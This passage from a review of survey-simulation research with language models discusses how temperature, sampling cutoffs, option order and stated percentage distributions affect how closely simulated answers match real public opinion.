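If option $i$ is more likely than option $j$, this ratio is above 1 at every temperature. Raising $T$ brings it closer to 1, so the shares approach equality, but the options stay in the same order. At $T=10$ the three options in the example get about 43, 29 and 27 per cent.

Changing the temperature therefore can't correct a model that favours a different answer from the public. Suppose the real public divides 20, 70 and 10 per cent on the same question. The total variation distance between the model and the public is 0.77 at $T=1$, 0.60 at $T=2$ and 0.41 at $T=10$, and it approaches 0.37, the distance for equal shares, as the temperature rises further. The distance is smallest at infinite temperature, where the model's preferences no longer affect the result. A researcher who looked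 only at the distance might think that the simulation was improving.

The same problem arises when public opinion is split between two extremes. On the car-ban question, 30 per cent of people chose each end of the scale and 20 per cent chose the middle. If a model assigns the highest probability to the middle answer, that answer will be at least as common as either end at any temperature.

Abels and colleagues point out that a higher temperature also tends to pull the average on an ordered scale towards the centre, because it spreads probability over all the answers. If a model at $T=1$ gives the five points of an agreement scale 2, 8, 10, 70 and 10 per cent, the average is 3.78. At $T=2$ the shares become 7, 15, 17, 44 and 17 per cent, and the average falls to 3.48. A researcher who raises the temperature only to get more varied answers therefore also makes the simulated public seem to agree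 less.

Their correction multiplies each option's probability by a second factor:

$$q_k\propto p_k^{1/T}e^{\beta r_k}$$

$r_k$ is the option's number on the scale, and the researcher chooses $\beta$ so that the average returns to its original value. In the example, a $\beta$ of about 0.25 gives 4, 10, 14, 48 and 24 per cent. The average is again 3.78, but the standard deviation rises from 0.81 to 1.04. Abels and colleagues used people's real answers to all the other questions to choose $T$ for each question, and the corrected distributions came much closer to the variety in people's answers. The method requires real answers to other questions, and it preserves the model's average even when that average is wrong.

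Researchers often take only the model's most likely answer, which amounts to a temperature of zero. In tests, lowering the temperature made the estimates of countries' average answers less accurate with every type of prompt.

### Cutting off unlikely outputs

Other settings remove the least likely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's probability. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

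These cutoffs can badly distort the simulated answers to a survey question. If three options have probabilities of 97, 2 and 1 per cent, a top-k of 2 removes the third. A top-p of 0.95 removes both the second and the third, because the first already exceeds 95 per cent, so every simulated respondent gives the same answer. If the program applies a temperature of 2 before the top-p cutoff, the two most likely options add up to only 92 per cent, and all three remain.

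In longer text, the cutoffs prevent nonsense. A model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them are wrong at any point in a sentence. If one sensible token has a probability of 99 per cent and 10,000 others share the remaining 1 per cent equally, the chance of drawing one of the others is 1 per cent at $T=1$, 9 per cent at 1.2, 34 per cent at 1.4 and 91 per cent at 2. The chance rises this quickly because a higher temperature increases the smallest probabilities by the largest factor, and there are so many of them.

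Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tried to make the answers of GPT-4's June 2023 version as varied as people's by raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 and 1.4, with prompts for Black and White men and women. By 1.4 the answers contained strings such as "potions cutramTes frequently sandwiched". Of the four measures of variety, only the share of unusual words and phrases exceeded the human level at 1.4, and only because the answers contained nonsense. Two measures of variation in meaning stayed below the human level, as did the number of points that the answers covered on a five-point scale.

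With multiple-choice questions, researchers can partly avoid the problem of stray tokens by reading only the probabilities of the option letters. If they sample a full answer instead, stray tokens show up as invalid answers.

### Random answers and real disagreement

Even when the answers stay coherent, temperature produces a different kind of variety than a population does. The variance decomposition for groups also works for individuals if each person is treated as a group of one who could be asked the same question many times. Real people tend to repeat their answers when asked again, so their disagreement is mostly between people, whereas temperature adds variation within each simulated person's answers.

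Imagine a town where 60 per cent of residents always say yes to a proposal and 40 per cent always say no. A model gives every simulated resident a 97 per cent chance of saying yes, whatever the profile. At a temperature of about 8.6, that chance falls to 60 per cent, and the simulated result matches the real one exactly. (Commercial services may not offer so high a setting, but a researcher who has the probabilities can apply any temperature afterwards.)

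The total variance matches too, at 0.24, but in the real town it all comes from differences between people, while in the simulation it all comes from random variation in each resident's answers. If a pollster repeated the survey a week later, nobody in the real town would change sides, but 48 per cent of the simulated residents would. Simulated tenants and homeowners would also split the same way, apart from chance, because every simulated resident has the same probability of giving each answer.

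Raising the temperature can widen a gap between groups, but only if the model already gives them different probabilities. Suppose the model gives tenants a 99 per cent chance of saying yes and homeowners 90 per cent. At $T=2$ the chances are about 91 and 75 per cent, so the gap grows from 9 points to 16. It shrinks to 11 points at $T=5$ and approaches zero as the temperature keeps rising. A temperature that gives the right overall spread of answers may give the wrong gap between groups.

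Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, object to treating repeated answers from one model as answers from different people. They argue that a model's repeated answers vary around a single fixed judgement, whereas people's answers vary because people judge differently.

Their own experiment shows how little a model's answers can vary. They asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate the ability of people described in short sentences, half of which contained "even" and half "only". On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave the sentences with "only" an average of 4.31. The model gave them a 5 every time, even though each prompt was run 20 times at a temperature of 1. The researchers also tried temperatures from 0 to 2 on a subset of the sentences, and the answers hardly changed. The formula explains why: if a model gives one of two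 answers a probability of 99.99 per cent at $T=1$, it still gives that answer 99 per cent of the time at $T=2$. The experiment tested judgements about language rather than opinions, but the same arithmetic applies to any question.

Adding information about individuals to the prompt can restore some of the missing variety without changing the temperature. In Lee and Wang (2026), *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, the open model Llama 3.1 70B answered six questions about how far people insist on the best option when choosing. Real people's answers had an average entropy of 2.20 bits per question, out of a possible 2.32. Without information about a respondent, the model's answers had an entropy of 1.24 bits, and 60 per cent of them fell on the midpoint. When each prompt included a real person's answers to a personality questionnaire, the entropy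 rose to 2.01 bits. No increase in temperature produced a comparable improvement.

### Tests on surveys and experiments

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found that a higher temperature helped only a little. They asked Phi-3, a small open model, 193 questions from the World Values Survey with identity prompts for ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 reduced the average distance between the model's answers and the real ones from 0.235 to 0.213, on a scale from 0 to 1. The variance of the answers, also on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.068 to 0.078, and the model gave the same answer every time on fewer questions.

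Invalid answers, which matched none of the options, became more common as the temperature rose. At 0.9, the setting that Williams and colleagues chose for their main analysis, they made up 5 to 6 per cent of the total. The variance stayed well below the human level at every temperature tested. Changing the model's training had a larger effect. The researchers also tested OpinionGPT, versions of a model fine-tuned on forum posts from particular groups. Its variance was 0.104 at a temperature of 0.6, higher than Phi-3 reached at 1.0, but it also produced more invalid answers than Phi-3 for nearly every group.

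*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) found that temperature had almost no effect on the answers of three commercial models, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models received detailed profiles of more than 10,000 respondents to a 2024 Eurobarometer survey of the European Union and answered questions about artificial intelligence. The researchers combined the answers into three scores from 1 to 4. Between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0, each average score stayed within about 0.02 of its value at the main setting of 0.5, and the spread changed little.

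The models' errors were just as stable. On attitudes to workplace uses of AI, Grok's average was 1.69 or 1.70 at all three temperatures, about 0.69 points too low. Gemini's standard deviation for the same score was a little over half the human one at each setting. On general attitudes to AI, by contrast, Grok's answers varied about a third more than people's did, so a higher temperature would not have helped even if it had increased the variation.

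The design makes a small temperature effect likely. Each score averages five or eight questions, so random changes in single answers partly cancel. The profiles also differ a lot, which probably accounts for most of the spread in scores. Simulated individuals changed more than the totals did, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97 for the same respondent's scores at different temperatures. The test stopped at a temperature of 1, so it doesn't show what a higher setting would do. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues warn that the same temperature doesn't produce the same amount of randomness in different companies' models, so a setting of 0.5 may not be equivalent in Gemini and Grok.

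The most favourable results come from behavioural experiments. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, 2025) repeated nine published experiments on business decisions with several GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In one, participants ran a shop for 25 days and decided each morning how many items to stock before three dice determined demand. The models often reproduced the main effect of an experiment but not the spread of people's decisions. Adjusting temperature together with top-k, top-p and min-p brought the distributions closer to the human ones, measured by Wasserstein distance, and did so more consistently than asking the models to reason step by step. In some cases, an open model with adjusted settings matched or beat a larger commercial model at its default settings.

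Adjusting sampling settings may work better for stocking decisions than for opinions. Many order quantities are plausible, and people's choices may scatter around a value that the model gets roughly right, so more varied sampling would produce numbers that people also choose. On a political question, the model's most likely answer may differ from people's most common answer. Choosing the best settings also requires human data for comparison.

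### Why one model responds and another does not

Bang, Kim and Min adjusted temperature in the same way for two open models of similar size and got very different results. They gave Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 26B the profiles of real people who had answered a US survey on climate policy, taxes and other issues. They chose among temperatures of 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 using half of the respondents, then tested the choice on the other half.

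The table shows two results from that test, after the researchers adjusted each method's answers to match each party's real results. The correlation error measures how far the correlations between all pairs of questions are from the real ones, so lower is better. Consistency is the share of variance that lies between simulated people, relative to how consistently real people answered when surveyed again ten days later, so a value of 1 is the human level.

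| Method | Qwen: correlation error | Qwen: consistency | Gemma: correlation error | Gemma: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 1.65 | 0.52 | 2.64 | 0.98 |
| Profile, higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 | 2.51 | 0.90 |
| Profile and a generated life story | 1.46 | 0.43 | 2.62 | 0.98 |
| Profile and stable personal traits, lower temperature | 1.68 | 0.95 | 1.84 | 1.24 |
| A second sample of real people | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

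Raising the temperature removed about a third of Qwen's error beyond that of a second human sample, but less than a tenth of Gemma's. The difference between the models was larger when the researchers adjusted the answers only to the overall results and not to each party's. In that case, Qwen's error fell from 2.19 to 1.59 and Gemma's from 3.42 to 3.28.

Qwen's probabilities are more spread out than Gemma's, so changing the temperature shifts a good deal of probability. Gemma's are more concentrated on one answer, and most of its answers stay the same even at a temperature above 1. Temperature therefore has the least effect on models like Gemma, whose answers most need more variety.

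Qwen's improvement also had drawbacks. Correlations between unrelated issues had been too strong, but they fell from 1.21 to 0.86 times the human level and became too weak, because random answers weaken any correlation. The simulated people also became less consistent. In the real survey, people moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint between the two waves in 8.1 per cent of cases. Qwen's simulated people did so in 14.9 to 18.1 per cent of cases with a higher temperature or the other standard methods in the comparison. A researcher who used them to track opinion over time would find about twice as much change as there really was.

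Lee and Wang also tested Qwen3.8 27B and found that a higher temperature made its correlations less accurate. They gave models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire, had them fill in another, and compared the correlation between the two questionnaires with the correlation in real people's answers. Qwen's average error rose from 0.228 at the default temperature of 0.8 to 0.314 at 1.2. The error rose from 0.254 to 0.363 for Llama 3.1 70B over the same range, and from 0.406 to 0.473 for Gemma 4 31B between 1.0 and 1.4.

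Extra noise can help or harm, depending on whether the correlations were already too strong, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. But Lee and Wang's temperature test is small. It covers six pairs of questionnaires with 40 simulated people for each, and chance alone can easily shift a correlation calculated from 40 people by 0.16. All three models got worse at each step, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't show how the same models would behave on political questions.

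### The case for varying temperature

In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that simulation researchers have paid too little attention to sampling settings. Few of the studies they reviewed mention temperature, and only three report trying different values. They cite an objection by Abdurahman and colleagues that a temperature of 1 reflects the model's confidence in its answer and has no meaning for comparisons with people. Anthis and colleagues accept that a model's probabilities don't directly represent human diversity, but they still recommend testing several temperatures. For instance, researchers could choose the temperature with the smallest total variation distance and use top-k or top-p to keep the text coherent.

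This advice is sensible for someone who has human answers to test against. But choosing a temperature by total variation distance alone is risky, because the distance can fall while the simulated people become less like real ones, as in the invented town.

Their more interesting proposal is to use different settings at different stages. A program could draw a simulated person's general features with high diversity, then the specific ones with less, so that the person's features stay consistent with each other. This addresses much of the objection about repeated draws, because the randomness helps create different people before they answer the survey.

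Bang, Kim and Min's results partly support the idea. In one comparison, they had the model write a short life story for each respondent at a temperature of 1 and added it to the profile. As the table shows, this barely affected Gemma and made Qwen less consistent. A temperature of 1 is only the usual default, so more varied stories written at a higher temperature might have done better.

The researchers' own method is similar and works better. It uses an ordinary random number generator, not the language model, to add lasting departures from the party line to the profiles. It then lowers the temperature to 0.15 so that each simulated person answers consistently. Both steps matter for Qwen. Its consistency was only 0.54 with the departures alone, and its correlation error rose to 2.46 with the lower temperature alone.

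## Asking for the percentages instead of one person's answer

A model given an identity prompt, a country prompt or a higher temperature usually still answers as one respondent at a time. A researcher can instead ask for a stated distribution, where a single reply gives the percentage of the whole group choosing each answer.

Asking for percentages should suit AI assistants, because post-training pushes them towards one preferred output for each prompt. A model can write the same list of percentages every time and still show how people disagree, which is lost if it always gives the same one person's answer.

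### Four ways to get a distribution

Researchers can read the probabilities a model gives the option letters, run the model many times and count its answers, ask for a string of 30 answers in one reply, or ask it to state a distribution. Separate runs are independent, so a model that gives option A a probability of 97 per cent will pick it about 97 times in 100. In a string, each letter also depends on the letters before it, and a long row of As can make a B more likely. A string of 30 can also only show percentages in steps of about 3.3 points. A stated distribution involves no counting, and its figures need not match the probabilities the model would give the letters.

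Meister and colleagues first compared letter probabilities, strings and stated distributions using a biased coin. They told models how often the coin lands heads and asked for a flip. If it lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the token for heads should have a probability of 0.7, but the actual token probabilities were often far off. The models came much closer when they wrote 30 flips in a row or stated the percentage. Missing knowledge can't explain the bad token probabilities, since the prompt gave the models the right number. Letter probabilities on a survey question may therefore be a poor guide to what a model has learned about public opinion.

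### Scores on politics, countries and books

Meister and colleagues used three sets of questions for the main test. The first was 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, with the real answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and White Americans. The second was 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, which they chose because countries disagreed on them. For the third set, which was new, they showed 346 people summaries of well-regarded books and asked how likely they were to read them. Each person saw 26 summaries from a list of 235.

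Some prompts only named the group, while others also included the group's real results on five other questions, usually the most similar ones available. The table shows the total variation distance from the real answers, averaged over both kinds of prompt and all three sets. A dash means there is no score.

| Model | Stated distribution | String of 30 answers | Letter probabilities | Letter probabilities, best temperature |
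|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

Giving every option an equal share scored 0.363. Every stated distribution and every string beat that score, but all three models did worse than it when the researchers read their letter probabilities. GPT-4 ranked second by one method and last by another, so researchers who used only letter probabilities would have concluded that it knew almost nothing about these groups.

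The method in the last column had an unfair advantage because the researchers chose each temperature by comparing the results with the real answers. GPT-4's stated distributions were still more accurate. Llama's score barely improved, probably because the search didn't include high enough temperatures. A high enough temperature makes all answers equally likely, which would have brought the score to 0.363.

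Meister and colleagues measure how much accuracy a model loses when it has to produce answers instead of describing them:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{TV_{\text{string}}}{TV_{\text{stated}}}-1$$

They call this the knowledge-to-simulation gap. It ranged from 9 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 44 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because even 30 draws from the true distribution differ from it by 0.115 on average. That noise might explain nearly all of GPT-3.5's gap, but it is too small to explain Opus's.

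Showing the models real results for other questions improved the strings of every model except GPT-3.5. It also reduced stereotypes. When the prompt only named the group, the models overestimated how likely Democrats were to read a given book. They put 13 per cent at "very unlikely" and 25 per cent at "very likely", but the real figures were 33 and 12 per cent. The examples removed much of this error. They have to come from an existing survey of the same group, so this helps most when a pollster wants to add questions on a subject that earlier polls have covered.

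The researchers also paid people to estimate the percentages for the US political questions and the books. These estimates were an average distance of 0.250 from the real answers, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 and 0.219 for Claude 3 Opus. This is a low standard for the models to beat, because people are known to misjudge the other party's opinions and nobody would publish their guesses as a poll.

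### Option order and the preference for A

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, raised a more basic objection to letter probabilities. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, about facts such as a person's sex, health insurance and income. The prompts named no group.

One question asks whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months. In the paper's illustration, a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11 when A means "yes", and gives A 0.80 and B 0.15 when A means "no". After rescaling so that the two options total 100 per cent, the model's answer is 88 per cent "yes" in the first order and 16 per cent in the second. The content of the question hardly affects the result, because the model gives A most of the probability in both orders.

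To measure this preference, the researchers asked each question with the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders, while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. For a question with $k$ options, the bias is

$$\text{A-bias}=P(\text{the model picks the letter A})-\frac1k$$

A model that responded only to the content would score zero. All the models had a substantial bias, and the smaller ones often picked the same letter almost every time.

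Averaging over the orders removes the bias, and in the birth example it gives 52 per cent "yes". But the base models' averaged answers were close to equal shares on every question, although real Americans split almost evenly on sex and very unevenly on recent births. The post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but all of these models were still closer overall to equal shares than to the census. The GPT-4 version that came nearest to the real answers was closer to the census on only 6 of the 25 questions.

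A model that gives every answer an equal share will appear to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose one group splits 55 to 45 on a question and another splits 90 to 10. A model that always answers 50 to 50 is 5 percentage points from the first group and 40 from the second, though its answer uses no information about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern across US states, and also across demographic groups and countries in the opinion surveys that earlier studies used.

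It offers another explanation for the finding by Santurkar and colleagues that base models came closest to Americans with lower incomes and moderate views. Among income and political groups, these are the ones whose answers to the Pew questions are spread most evenly across the options. People aged 65 and over and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent badly, have the least evenly spread answers of any age or marital group. The models may still have leanings, but a ranking of groups by their similarity to the models is weak evidence of that unless it accounts for how evenly each group's answers are spread.

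The newest models in that study date from 2024, but option order still matters in later ones. Chen and colleagues reversed the answer options given to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This changed about 10 per cent of the models' single answers to the US General Social Survey, compared with 1 to 3 per cent when the researchers ran the same prompt again. On the World Values Survey, it changed 14 per cent of Sonnet's answers and 23 per cent of Haiku's.

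Asking a model for percentages avoids its preference for one letter but can create the same false resemblance to evenly divided groups. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked the open model OLMo 3.1 32B for percentages without naming a country, then ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely they matched. Mongolia came second, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be nearly evenly divided, and so are the percentages that models tend to state. Across the World Values Survey, the real answers had an average normalised entropy of 0.77, where 1 is a perfectly even split. The figure was 0.83 to 0.87 for three models' stated percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for their letter probabilities.

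Letter probabilities are too concentrated here and too even in the census study, but the two results are compatible. A model that always picks A gives a single answer when the options are in any one order, and equal shares for all the answers once a researcher averages over every order.

### Stated distributions from newer models

Asking for percentages still works better in newer models. In their July 2026 benchmark, Chen and colleagues gave four models the profiles of real respondents, asked either for one answer or for the probability that the respondent would choose each option, and then pooled the results. Asking for probabilities brought Claude Sonnet 4.6's results much closer to the real population's answers. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two fell from 0.082 to 0.017 on the General Social Survey and from 0.274 to 0.037 on the World Values Survey. Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3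 70B improved by similar amounts.

The method was less reliable with smaller models. On the World Values Survey, where many questions have ten options, 85 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 40 per cent of Haiku's were invalid. Sonnet and the larger Llama had no invalid replies. Chen and colleagues limited replies to 100 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer lists.

Asking for percentages did not stop the models from exaggerating group differences. On the US survey, the share of variation explained by group membership exceeded the real share by a median of 0.104 for Sonnet's percentages and 0.081 for its single answers. On the international survey, the excess was about the same for both methods. Asking for percentages also didn't help much in predicting individuals' answers. Sonnet's most probable answer was right for 58.9 per cent of the US respondents, the same as a lookup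 table of real answers by demographic group. For the international respondents, it was right for 27.7 per cent, compared with 38.8 per cent for the table.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods using 32 million simulated answers from ten open models. It also simulated one respondent at a time and then combined the results by subgroup. For the 2025 German election, the percentages that models stated were closer to the real subgroup results than first-token probabilities were, by 0.30 in total variation distance. Single answers in a fixed format were closer by 0.29, so most of the improvement came from not using token probabilities. Asking for percentages helped more on the 2016 US election, where it did better than asking for single answers by about 0.07.

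*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of post-training on each task separately. It tested the base and post-trained versions of three open models on 59 Pew questions about economics. In one task, the models answered in free text as interviewees, and another model sorted their answers into the survey's options. In the other, the models stated percentages. The table shows the average total variation distance for the US public as a whole and for six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants.

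| Model | Stated: base | Stated: post-trained | Interviews: base | Interviews: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

Post-training made the interviews far worse, even at a temperature of 1.5, but slightly improved the stated percentages in the two larger models. In the interviews, the post-trained models roughly doubled the real differences between groups, while the base models shrank them to about 70 per cent.

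A strong assistant model is the better choice for estimating percentages alone, though anyone who needs simulated people who talk has a reason to prefer a base model. When asked to state the percentages, Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.142, which is 48 per cent lower than the 0.271 from assuming equal shares for every answer. Claude 3 Opus achieved a 38 per cent reduction in the 2024 benchmark, but the questions differed, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress.

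Newer models' answers still vary less than people's, so the method is still needed. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had models predict individual people's personality questionnaires, traits and choices in economic games. The standard deviation of the predictions was 53 per cent of the human level for Claude Opus 5, 63 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

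Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help. Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent improvement for subgroups when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, and some results got worse. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that the match with human answers declined steadily as prompts asked for more explicit reasoning, which it attributes to written arguments committing the model to one answer. That explanation applies most directly to simulated individuals. A model reasoning about how a population divides could consider several views, but these results give no reason to assume that this improves the percentages.

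The percentages a model states also match people's answers better than they match the answers the model gives in those people's place. Liu and colleagues asked three models to represent particular countries, and compared the answer with the highest stated percentage to the answer whose letter the model gave the highest probability. The two differed on 37 per cent of questions. Neither was clearly better at finding the public's most common answer, so the stated percentages were better mainly in how they spread responses across the options.

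The researchers then mixed the two, using a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$D=w\,D_{\text{letters}}+(1-w)\,D_{\text{stated}}$$

Across six models and the three datasets from the 2024 benchmark, the mixture agreed with the model's own top answer 95.6 per cent of the time, up from 71.6 per cent for the stated distribution alone. Its entropy almost exactly matched that of the real answers, but its average distance from them rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture is useful for predicting how a simulated agent will behave, but a pollster would be better off with the unmixed percentages.

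### Correcting the percentages with human data

If stated percentages are wrong in a regular way, a small amount of real data might correct them. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, fitted a statistical model that predicts the real percentage for an option from the percentage a language model gives it. If the language model gives four options 60, 20, 20 and 0 per cent and the real shares are 25, 50, 10 and 15, that question supplies four training pairs, such as 60 and 25. The researchers then applied the correction to new questions and rescaled the results to add up to 100 per cent.

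The correction improved the match in about 95 per cent of the combinations of language model, method and survey. Fitting it took only one to ten real distributions. Kambhatla and colleagues used three surveys and scored the match from 0 to 1 with the same formula as the OpinionQA alignment score. With prompts that named a group, the five main models' average score across the surveys rose from 0.81 to 0.86 for stated distributions and from 0.64 to 0.85 for repeated single answers. However, the correction made the match worse for some groups.

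These gains may have little to do with the language models. The correction uses only the size of a percentage, not the question or the option, so when a model is badly wrong, the safest correction is to pull every percentage towards the middle. On the World Values Survey, when the prompts named no group, the corrected score was 0.803 in 9 of 15 combinations, covering four different language models. One would expect identical scores if the correction had discarded the models' percentages and given every option an equal share. Equal shares can score well on this scale, as the car-ban example showed. A pollster who tries such a correction should therefore compare the result with equal shares and with the real distributions used to fit the correction.

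### What the percentages can replace

A stated distribution can stand in for a rough estimate of how a group divides on one question. It contains no respondents. If a model states that 60 per cent of a city supports a rent cap and 50 per cent supports a ban on cars, the share that supports both could be anything from 10 to 50 per cent. In general, for shares $p$ and $q$,

$$\max(0,\,p+q-1)\;\le\;\text{both}\;\le\;\min(p,q)$$

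A researcher could also ask for the percentage of people who would give each combination of answers, but 20 questions with five options each have about 95 trillion combinations. Data from a real survey already show how answers combine, because the same people answered every question.

When a simulation needs individual answers, Meister and colleagues suggest drawing them from the percentages with a random number generator. This gives the right variety of answers to each question, but unless the researcher adds a link between questions, a simulated person's views on rent will be unrelated to their views on cars. Asking for percentages separately for each profile, as Chen and colleagues did, partly links the questions but also brings back the exaggerated group differences.

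A model's separate replies can also contradict each other. In a city where half the residents are tenants and half are homeowners, a model might state 80 per cent support among tenants, 40 per cent among homeowners and 52 per cent overall, when the first two figures imply 60. Checking such sums is easy and needs no human data. Figures that pass the check can still be wrong, because estimates based on stereotypes can also be consistent.

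The model may also be repeating a published poll. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA consist of public survey results, and the Pew questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used date from 2019, years before the models' training ended. Chen and colleagues used only recent waves of the General Social Survey to reduce this problem, and they note that memorised results would especially help with population totals. A model that repeats an old result can score well on a benchmark even if opinion has since changed. *ChronoCulture* (2026) tests whether a model can distinguish an earlier year from a later one by naming the survey year in the prompt and asking for each year's percentages.

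Recall can't explain all of the results, because the book ratings in the 2024 benchmark were new and the Llama 3 models that Ahnert and colleagues tested came out before researchers surveyed German voters about the 2025 election. But the German test also gave the models individual voters' profiles, so it doesn't show how well a model could estimate a national result without them.

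## Why models give the average or the approved answer

A model that gives reasonable percentages for a group can still give nearly the same answer every time it answers as one of the group's members. That answer may be the average or most common one, or it may be the socially approved one. The two are easy to confuse because most people often hold the approved view. Suppose that 30 per cent of adults say they gave to charity last month. The model has given the most common answer if everyone in a silicon sample says no, and the approved answer if everyone says yes. Both samples lack the disagreement found among real adults, but probably for different reasons.

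### Averages that match and spread that does not

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers gave GPT-3.5 the traits of 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020. For each person, the model estimated, from 0 to 100, how warmly they felt towards groups such as Muslims, Christians and the two main parties. Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one, but that is a generous margin, since a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average. The simulated ratings also varied less than the real ones, especially for racial and religious groups.

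Political scientists often use survey data to estimate how traits such as age or party relate to opinions. For 48 per cent of these estimates, the results differed significantly between the simulated and real data, and in about a third of those cases the sign was reversed. The simulated answers also vary too little, which would mislead anyone planning a survey. Based on the simulated data, 33 people would be enough to detect a rise in hostility between the parties since 2012 with 99 per cent certainty. With the real effect and spread, it would take about 300.

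The results also depended on the prompt and the date. Errors for politically charged groups grew sharply when the profiles left out political traits. The same prompt gave different ratings in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model. The coldest ratings became warmer, and the warmest fell slightly.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that, for nearly every identity and measure, free-text answers from each of the four models they tested were more alike than those of real people with that identity. When asked about life as a non-binary person, for example, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, while one real participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter complicated. When answers were sorted onto five-point scales, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only about three of the five points. People placed their own answers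 on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models', which may have affected the count, but measures based on the text itself gave the same result.

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues gave four newer models the profiles of Europeans and compared the models' answers with those people's own. The table shows the results for general attitudes to AI, scored from 1 to 4. It also includes results from a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, which the researchers fitted to other respondents' real answers.

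| Source | Correlation with individuals' real scores | Error in the average | Spread relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.52 | −0.01 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | −0.01 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.38 | −0.02 | 0.85 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.37 | −0.18 | 1.33 |

The random forest predicted individuals best and had the narrowest spread. This is what statistical theory predicts. If $Y$ is a person's real score and $f$ is the best possible prediction from the person's profile, then

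$$\operatorname{corr}(Y,f)=\frac{\operatorname{sd}(f)}{\operatorname{sd}(Y)}$$

If a profile allows predictions to correlate with real scores at only 0.5, the predictions should therefore have half the spread of the real scores. A good forecaster leaves out the rest of the spread, which comes from differences between people that the profile doesn't describe.

A narrow spread does not prove that a model is biased. If a model answers an identity prompt with its best guess about the person, its answers will bunch around the average even when the guesses are as good as possible. Such guesses are useful for predicting individuals but make a poor silicon sample. More spread isn't always better, though. Grok's scores varied more than people's and had the largest error in the average.

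Differences between groups can be too large even when the overall spread is too small. Gemini's scores had 78 per cent of the human spread, but its averages for people with different levels of education were 1.5 times as far apart as the real ones. The models usually put age and education groups in roughly the right order. Their country averages were less reliable. For the same set of questions, the correlations between these and the real averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.73.

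### How answers fit together

Even if a model gets the distribution right on every question, it may combine the answers wrongly. Williams and colleagues tested this with Phi-3 and with OpinionGPT, the versions of Phi-3 fine-tuned on forum posts. Each simulated answer came from a separate run, so no simulated person had answered two questions, and the researchers correlated the average answers of their ten groups instead. For example, if groups that value religion more tend to be less accepting of divorce, the two questions have a negative correlation. They calculated these correlations for all pairs of 175 questions and compared the pattern with the one in the World Values Survey.

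The pattern from identity prompts had a correlation of only 0.158 with the human pattern. OpinionGPT's correlation was lower, at 0.090, even though it had matched the answers to single questions better than identity prompts did for eight of the ten groups. For comparison, the patterns from two random halves of the human sample had a correlation of 0.999, and scrambling the human data brought the correlation to about zero. Identity prompts also gave the model a lower variance than it had without a prompt, while OpinionGPT's variance was often higher than people's.

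The test covers one small model, and correlations across ten groups are weak evidence of how one person's opinions fit together. Lee and Wang got a much better result by giving each simulated person a real person's answers to a psychological questionnaire. Across 139 pairings of questionnaires, the simulated correlations correlated with the human ones at 0.70 to 0.73, and 83 to 87 per cent had the right sign. But the simulated scores correlated at only 0.15 to 0.21 with the scores of the real people they represented.

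### Telling approved answers from common ones

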